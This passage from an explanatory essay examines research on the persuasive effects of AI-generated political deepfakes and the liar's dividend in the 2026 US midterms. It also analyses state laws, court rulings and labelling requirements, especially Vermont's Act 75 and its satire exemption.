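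The effects in the John Carter experiments, 0.60 and 0.96 standard deviations, are more than ten times that size, but this doesn't mean a labelled deepfake is that much more powerful than a campaign ad. Coppock and his colleagues tried to change people's opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which most Americans had formed years earlier, while Clark and Lewandowsky gave people the first and only fact they had about a stranger.

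Barari and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2020 by testing both kinds of message in the same experiment. Some participants saw a traditional attack ad in their feed, while others saw the Warren deepfake instead. The deepfake did not produce significantly more negative feeling than the ad. Brennen's scepticism therefore has better support than the gloomier forecasts, but this is one experiment with one politician, and its deepfake is now six years old.

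The effect on viewers' feelings still matters. Sponsors spend billions on ordinary ads because small effects can decide close races. But if a fake auction harms Finch about as much as a conventional ad with ominous music and an unflattering photograph, the case against it has to rest on its being false or on its effect on people's trust in everything else.

### Doubting footage that is real

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that he worries less about people being duped by a fake than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a group that helped write several states' AI election laws, likewise told Jackson that fakes give cover to people who really have done something wrong.

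Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. Politicians were already trying to use it in 2024. Tuquero recalls that Trump claimed a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters and a montage of his own gaffes were AI-generated, though both were real. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN linked him to offensive posts on a pornographic forum.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, 15,287 American adults learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The politician either added that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

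Denials raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. The increase was between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video, which political psychologists consider roughly a medium-sized effect. In the first of the two, about 44 percent of readers opposed the politician when there was no reply, compared with 32 to 34 percent after a denial. Lying also helped a politician more than apologising did.

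When people had watched the scandal on video, dismissing it as a deepfake produced no significant gain in support in three of the four tests. The exception was the rallying message in November 2022, just after a bitterly partisan midterm. It raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The denials also didn't generally reduce people's trust in the media.

Persily could answer that this is the result most likely to be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022, and neither group had been through an election season with lifelike deepfakes of candidates singing. Claims that a video was faked, which were strange in 2021, are now ordinary. Only half of the viewers in the 2026 Utah study recognised a real video as authentic, which suggests that video has lost some of the credibility that protected it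 in the earlier tests. But the Utah study didn't include any denials, so it can't show whether one would now succeed.

Other experiments show that warnings and accusations can make people discount genuine footage. In the John Carter study, a false warning on the real video cut the share of people who judged him guilty based on the video from about 90 to 66 percent. Even the general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not significantly change how many people thought the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such general reminders. A team that included the communication researcher Franziska Marquart attached accusations of misinformation or disinformation to an authentic video message and resurveyed 788 people. The accusations made the video less credible for at least three days but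 did not change people's policy preferences.

Partisans already tend to doubt real footage that makes their own side look bad or the other side look good. When Barari and colleagues showed people a real clip of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a post-election deal, 50 percent of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with only 20 percent of Democrats. In another real clip, Trump urged Americans to be careful about COVID-19, and 81 percent of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 58 percent of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the real videos than about the fake ones.

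These experiments don't test the effect of the ads themselves. They test what happens when someone claims that something is fake, or when a researcher attaches a false warning. Persily fears that people who have seen a season of AI-generated ads will start to doubt real footage without any prompting. Testing that would mean showing some people the ads and then measuring their trust in something genuine. The closest attempt used a well-known 2018 video in which an artificial Obama insults Trump. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, people who saw versions edited to hide the trick were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw the full video with its explanation, but they were much more likely to be unsure whether the video was real.

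An ad like Finch's might do less of this kind of damage than a good forgery, because a viewer who laughs at the sequins knows the ad is fake. Ads that fool people at first and then turn out to be fake seem most likely to make them distrust video.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites research that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of any one candidate. That agrees with Persily but seems at odds with the experiments on Pelosi and Buma, in which it was opinions of the candidate that changed. Nobody has yet measured both harms on one scale with the same ads, so Persily's ranking is a judgement about future effects. It seems reasonable, because a fake about Finch can damage one person for a week or so, but any politician with something to hide could benefit if people get used to dismissing real recordings.

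### What the public expects

Most Americans would probably agree with all of these warnings. FiftyPlusOne cites a Marist poll from early March 2026 in which 85 percent expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In a May poll by Siena University and *The New York Times*, 16 percent of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35 percent mostly bad.

These polls measure how worried people are about misinformation. People can expect it to spread without having seen any, and they usually expect it to fool others. Public worry was also high before the 2024 election, but the flood of AI deception that experts had predicted did not happen. Tuquero reports that satire was the largest category of political deepfakes that researchers recorded that year.

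Worry about fakes can still contribute to harm, because people who expect fakes everywhere have a reason to reject a real recording they find inconvenient. Katie Sanders, the editor-in-chief of PolitiFact, told The Texas Tribune that people who feel they can't believe what they see may become inclined to believe nothing. The 85 percent figure gives some idea of how many people might be receptive to a politician's excuse that a real video was fake, though it doesn't measure how many the ads misled.

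### Why the results on election night don't settle it

Republicans and their allies ran AI-generated ads that showed James Talarico singing in a dress and rewriting Genesis in crayon, but he won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republicans, who had sponsored most of the AI-generated ads, lost badly up and down the ballot, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

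Talarico's win shows only that any harm the ads did was too small to make him lose, not that they failed. If they cut his margin from four points to three, for example, they worked fairly well. They might also have had no effect, or annoyed enough people to help him. We can't tell which happened from the vote count, because nobody can rerun the election without the ads.

Comparing many races doesn't isolate the ads' effect. Sponsors attack only candidates who have a chance of winning, so the targets of AI-generated ads would tend to do better than other candidates even if every ad hurt them. A national swing against Republicans would also have defeated many of the ads' sponsors regardless of what they aired.

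*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* mentions a Louisiana mayoral candidate who partly blamed his defeat on a deepfake ad. He may be right, but losing doesn't prove that the ad worked, just as Talarico's victory doesn't prove that the other ads failed.

An experiment could answer the question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point shift in a close race, researchers would need to survey about 40,000 people who had seen an ad and 40,000 who hadn't. They would need far fewer if they also asked everyone beforehand how they planned to vote and looked for changes. Streaming services already choose which ads each household sees, so a sponsor could withhold an ad from randomly chosen households and compare the two groups afterward. Sponsors are best placed to run such a test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

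## Can laws and labels separate satire from deception?

Vermont's legislators had already tried to separate satire from deception when Hank Poitras posted the dumpster video. Act 75, which the governor signed on March 5, 2026, lets people publish fakes of candidates but requires them to label realistic, damaging ones unless they are satire.

Matt Birong, the state representative who later called the video "bonkers", told Seven Days before the bill passed that its drafters had to protect election information without violating free speech. He said they did this largely by requiring people to disclose how they had created something. The bill had gained support because of an illegal robocall campaign before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged voters to skip the election. Nobody could have called the robocalls a joke, which made them a much simpler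 case than a video of a congresswoman in a dumpster.

### What Act 75 requires

Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), an image, video or audio recording of a person needs a label if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody created or intentionally manipulated it with digital technology. AI is only one example, so an altered photograph counts too.
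- It appears to a reasonable person to be a realistic representation of a candidate, and it injures a candidate's reputation. (A separate clause covers realistic fakes of anyone who tries to influence an election unduly by giving voters materially false information.)
- The person who distributes it knows that it is deceptive in this sense.
- The person distributes it within 90 days before an election in Vermont.
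- It is not satire or parody, and none of the exemptions for news reports, broadcasters and online platforms applies.

The label must tell viewers that digital technology manipulated or generated the material, which "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". On a video, it must stay on screen throughout in easily readable text. The Massie ad shows its notice at the start, Kat Wall's at the end, and Paxton's after twenty seconds, so all three would break this rule.

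Vermont held its primary on August 11 and its general election on November 3, so the 90-day periods before them overlapped. If both votes count, the act applied continuously from May 13 until election day. The attorney general's office evidently thought the primary counted, because Poitras posted his video 65 days before the primary but 149 days before the general election.

The knowledge requirement is stricter than in an earlier draft, which also covered people who "should have known" that their material was deceptive. Coleman (2025) objected to that draft in testimony for FIRE, a national free speech group. Under the final wording, someone who shares a fake honestly believing that it is real, or that everyone will see the joke, has a good defence.

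The maximum fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for another within five years, with higher limits if the person intended to cause violence. A $1,000 fine might deter someone with a YouTube channel but is unlikely to deter a super PAC that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on a single ad. A candidate can also ask a court to stop the distribution of an unlabelled fake, which would probably matter more to a well-funded sponsor.

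### A vampire, a dumpster and a tax

To see how the act applies to particular ads, suppose that someone in Vermont had distributed three of the year's fakes during the 90 days: the cartoon of James Talarico as the vampire "Taxula", the dumpster video of Becca Balint, and Dan Patrick's video of Vikki Goodwin cheering for taxes.

| Condition in Act 75 | "Taxula" | Balint in the dumpster | Goodwin cheering for taxes |
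|---|---|---|---|
| Made or altered digitally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic to a reasonable person | No | The person perhaps, the event no | Yes, at least at first |
| Injures a candidate's reputation | Doesn't matter | Arguable | Probably |
| Distributor knows it is deceptive | Doesn't matter | Hard to prove | Easier to prove |
| Exempt as satire or parody | Doesn't matter | Very probably | Disputed |
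| Needs a label | No | Probably not | Yes, unless it is parody |

The vampire fails the realism test, so nobody has to decide whether it is satire. The dumpster video is harder because "realistic representation" could refer to the person or to the event. An artificial Balint with her face and voice is arguably a realistic representation of her, even if no sensible viewer thinks Mark Coester picked her up with a backhoe. California's law on election deepfakes was clearer on this point. It covered material that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be "an authentic record" of what it showed (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

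Patrick's video is the kind of fake the act seems designed for, because it shows a candidate saying things she never said in a plausible setting. But Patrick's campaign called it a parody, and the act doesn't define parody or satire.

This omission matters because the act already excludes cartoons that no reasonable person would take for a realistic representation. Officials therefore need the exemption only for difficult cases, in which something looks real and its maker says it was a joke, and it gives them no test for deciding those cases.

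A required label can also mislead viewers when an ad uses real quotations. The clause on candidates doesn't expressly require that anything in the material be false. An ad like the National Republican Senatorial Committee's, in which an artificial Talarico reads his real posts, could therefore need a label stating that it depicts speech that did not occur. The label would be accurate about the reading and the invented "So true", but a viewer could easily conclude from it that Talarico hadn't written the posts.

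### The inquiry into the dumpster video

Charity Clark, Vermont's attorney general, opened an investigation. Seven Days reported that Poitras received a letter from her office on June 12, five days after he posted the video. He sued Clark in federal court on July 8, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and in early September a judge blocked the investigation.

The decision gave Poitras what he wanted, and in that sense Flavin is right to call it a successful challenge to the law. But it blocked one investigation, which is much narrower than striking down a statute, and a month later Flavin was still writing about Act 75 in the present tense. Other Vermonters who make such videos have good reason to feel encouraged, but they can't assume the act no longer applies to them.

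An investigation under the act can burden a satirist who would probably never have to pay a fine. Once the attorney general has reason to believe that someone has violated the act, she can demand documents and written answers under oath, and require the person to appear and testify. Her notice must include a warning that a knowing and intentional violation can be prosecuted as a crime. Anyone who hides or destroys evidence to avoid the investigation faces a fine of up to $5,000, five times the maximum for a first failure to label.

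In Clark's defence, the act makes knowledge essential, and officials investigate to find out what somebody knew and intended. Her office's question about whether Poitras wanted the video to look realistic was therefore relevant. But she could have considered the satire exemption first, by watching the whole video. If the backhoe and the beret were enough to make it satire, the AI tools he used didn't matter.

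### Who decides what is satire?

A Montana case brought this problem before a court. The state's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated election material that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. It applies in the 60 days before an election and, like Act 75, exempts satire.

Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, ran a political committee that sent voters mailers with AI-generated pictures of sitting legislators. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a summary by Bartel's lawyers, describes a mailer that criticized support for a higher gas tax by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Others showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins. Candidates and their allies filed complaints, and Bartel sued in May 2026.

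The state's election regulator, Commissioner Christopher Gallus, then agreed with Bartel about the pictures. On August 20, the day before a court hearing, he declared that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records and that he would dismiss all three complaints. He didn't need any more facts to decide this, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute, which presents the episode as a victory for its client, complained that a citizen shouldn't need months of proceedings and a federal lawsuit to learn that he may ridicule politicians.

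Gallus's decision can support either side. It suggests that officials can recognise satire, as the exemption requires. But it came months after the complaints were filed. If they had been filed in September or October, Bartel might have had to choose between adding a disclaimer and waiting until after the vote to find out whether he needed one.

On September 16, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Flavin, Watters was concerned that satire exemptions force officials to make subjective judgments about protected speech, and Flavin points out that Act 75 has the same exemption. Watters only barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee while the case continues, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) and O'Neil's *Judge rules against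 enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Flavin therefore overstates the ruling by writing that she struck the law down.

Watters's objection is strong, even though judges and juries already decide what counts as satire in libel cases. A libel case normally begins with a person who says that a publication harmed them and has to prove it. In Montana, by contrast, political opponents could start an official proceeding with a complaint, and they had an obvious motive to do so before an election.

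Flavin also cites researchers at Purdue University, who found that most political deepfakes aren't intended to mislead but that distinguishing satire from deception has proved "legally intractable". Wack, Walker and colleagues also found that deceptive examples are a minority. "Intractable" seems right for ads like Patrick's, where the two sides disagree about whether there was a joke, but it is too pessimistic for the picture of gas pumps full of money, which the Montana regulator could classify just by looking at it.

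### What earlier cases protect

American courts dealt with fake political speech long before AI. In 1983, *Hustler* magazine published a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a famous conservative preacher, appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader could believe the advertisement described real events, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

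The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). It held that public figures can't win damages for the distress a parody causes, even a cruel or disgusting one, unless they prove that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

This decision strongly protects the dumpster scene, but it is less helpful for judging the words of an AI-generated politician. The *Hustler* parody didn't mislead readers about Falwell's policy views, whereas the *Sound of Music* ad could mislead viewers about Talarico's views on surgery for minors. A court would have to decide whether the lyrics implied a factual claim or merely exaggerated.

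The other leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerns plain lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck down that law. False speech doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, although governments can punish particular kinds, such as fraud and defamation.

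That principle has been difficult for deepfake laws to overcome. Hawaii's law prohibited people from distributing deceptive media without a disclaimer in reckless disregard of the risk of harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A federal court struck it down in January 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court relied on *Alvarez* and noted that defamation and fraud usually require actual harm, whereas Hawaii's law required only the risk of it. Act 75 is somewhat safer because it covers only material that "injures" a reputation, though it doesn't specify how to prove the injury.

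California's law, AB 2839, had the opposite problem to Montana's. It allowed satirical deepfakes only if they carried a disclaimer of a prescribed size and wording. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He wrote that fear of manipulated media gave lawmakers no "unbridled license to bulldoze over the longstanding tradition of critique, parody, and satire", a passage Coleman quoted to Vermont's legislators. Mendez thought people could answer a deceptive video with more speech.

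Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee and two creators. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he accepted California's compelling interest in honest elections but found that a less restrictive law could have protected it. He also found that the law both censored and compelled speech. Any recipient of a deceptive video could sue for damages, so satirists had to worry about lawsuits from offended viewers as well as from the politician.

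Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required online platforms to remove such content. According to The Washington Times (2025), he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Vermont avoided that conflict by exempting platforms.

Vermont's legislators knew about these decisions. A copy of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's August ruling, *Kohls v Bonta* (2025), was in the bill's committee file by mid-January 2026. Act 75 seems to respond to that ruling, since it doesn't make satirists label their work. Exempting satire avoids California's problem of requiring those labels, but it raises Montana's problem of needing someone to identify satire.

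A legislature could cover only material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Obvious satire would then need no separate exemption. This would remove some of the guesswork, but it might not satisfy a judge like Mendez, because California's law already used that test and he still thought the state had gone further than it needed to.

The law is less settled than these defeats suggest. The California, Hawaii and Montana decisions all came from trial courts in the same federal appeals circuit, so none binds a judge in Vermont. Minnesota has gone further than requiring labels and banned deepfakes meant to influence elections. In February 2026, a federal appeals court left that ban in force during a lawsuit by a state legislator, Mary Franson. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Franson had waited 16 months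 before asking the lower court to block the ban, which undercut her claim of urgency. The ruling allowed Minnesota to enforce the ban in an election year, but didn't endorse it.

### Thirty-one state laws and no federal rule

By October 2026, according to Flavin, 31 states had laws on AI in political media, nearly twice the 16 that Loreben Tuquero counted in 2024. Most of these laws rely on labels. They differ enough that the same ad could be legal without a label in one state, need one in another and be illegal in Minnesota.

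No federal rule requires an AI label on a political ad. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed that stations disclose AI in political ads, but the proposal had not become a rule by the midterms. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules for AI, saying that the existing federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used.

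That ban mainly stops a campaign from damaging its opponent by pretending to speak for them. A fake message presented as coming from the opponent's headquarters might well violate it. The ban is much less useful against the Talarico ad because the committee that made it did not pretend that Talarico had paid for it.

Broadcasters can't require labels on candidates' own ads either, because federal law forbids stations to censor them, so Act 75 exempts stations that have to carry them. Whether viewers see a label therefore depends largely on the sponsor, who usually has the least interest in showing one.

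### Do viewers notice labels, and do they help?

The faint "AI generated" label in the corner of the Talarico ad shows how ineffective a label can be. On a phone, the words would be tiny, and most viewers would probably watch the face in the middle of the screen.

Labels are usually easier to notice in experiments than in campaign ads. Even with explicit warnings, the video in the John Carter study still had some influence on viewers, and a warning that people can easily miss is unlikely to work better.

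Even a label that people notice may give them the wrong kind of information. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, then at the University of Zurich, asked almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to rate news headlines. The label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labeling a headline as false had about three times as much effect.

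The result comes from headlines, not campaign ads, but it fits the problem with the Talarico ad well. An "AI generated" label gives viewers reason to be a little more suspicious of everything in the ad. That suspicion is useful for the invented "So true" but misleading for the posts, which were real.

Labels can also change what viewers think of the sponsor. Scott Babwah Brennen and his colleagues at New York University tested this in 2024 by showing people ads for fictional candidates. Some ads had labels modelled on state laws. The labels made viewers think less of the candidate who had used AI, even when the use was harmless. On attack ads, the labels backfired by hurting the candidate who made the attack.

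A campaign that labels an ad as AI-generated loses support among voters, even if the AI only made a skyline. This would please anyone who wants to discourage attack ads with deepfakes, but it also gives sponsors a reason to leave the label off, as they did on most of the ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count. Without a label, a campaign can use a forged quotation and lose no support unless somebody catches it.

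The backlash also weakens the legal case for labels. If a disclaimer lowers viewers' opinion of the speaker, a court has more reason to treat it as a real burden, especially on someone who used AI for something innocent. Supporters then have a harder time describing it as a small addition that leaves the speaker's message alone.

Widespread labelling could even make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because people who are used to seeing a notice on AI-generated ads may assume that an ad without one is real. This would matter less if nearly every sponsor complied, but a state can't expect compliance from an anonymous account or a committee that will dissolve after the election.

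### Labels, free speech and deception without AI

Despite these problems, there is a reasonable case for labels. They are much less drastic than Minnesota's ban because they let the ad run, so voters can still hear the criticism. They also help people who would otherwise have no way to tell that a video is fake. Few viewers need a label to know that Balint wasn't in a dumpster, but many would probably want one on the video of Goodwin at the football game. The warnings in the John Carter study also reduced the deepfake's influence substantially, but didn't eliminate it.

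The Vermont branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) still worried about how such a law would affect political debate. Its advocacy director, Falko Schilling, told a House committee that the bill affected speech about candidates and elections, which the First Amendment protects most strongly (*Testimony of Falko Schilling, ACLU of Vermont*, 2025). A label law also affects people it never penalises, because someone who isn't sure whether a joke counts as satire may decide not to post it, and there is no way to count the jokes withheld for this reason.

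Birong answered that disclosure restricts very little, since anyone can say what they like if they add the notice. That is a good answer for a super PAC with lawyers and an editing suite. But for Poitras, the burden came from the investigation, which began even though he had a strong claim to the exemption. Vermont could keep labels and reduce that burden by defining satire and requiring the attorney general to rule it out before she demands answers under oath.

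Brennen instead favours regulating deception regardless of the tool used. The ad that dropped the lock from Talarico's remark about the border supports this approach. A label law could apply to the ad but not to Paxton and the other critics who had made the same cut without AI, although they all misled voters about the same remark.

A rule against deception also wouldn't restrict harmless uses of AI. A campaign would have to label an invented handshake or skyline only if the picture gave voters a materially false idea. Act 75 is already partly a rule of this kind, because it covers any digital manipulation and requires injury to a reputation, but it wouldn't cover a misleading quotation in a printed leaflet.

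A general ban on political deception conflicts with *Alvarez*. Ohio once had such a ban, which prohibited false statements about candidates without mentioning technology and let people complain to a state commission. In 2010, Congressman Steve Driehaus used it against an anti-abortion group that planned a billboard about his vote on health care. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016, partly because opponents could use complaints to tie up a speaker just before an election. Bartel made much the same objection in Montana ten years later.

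A narrower rule about quotations might have a better chance. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case about a journalist's altered quotations, the Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words isn't enough to show a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. That test applies with or without AI, and it focuses on the words, which caused the more serious disputes over the 2026 ads. It would allow an artificial Schumer to repeat what the real one had told a reporter. The missing lock would probably fail the test, and so might some of the rewritten sentences in Paxton's Genesis ad.

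It would still require judging satire, since a court would have to decide whether viewers took the words for a quotation. It would also be slow. Goodwin could sue over the happiness tax and perhaps win, but not in the seven weeks between Patrick's video and the election.
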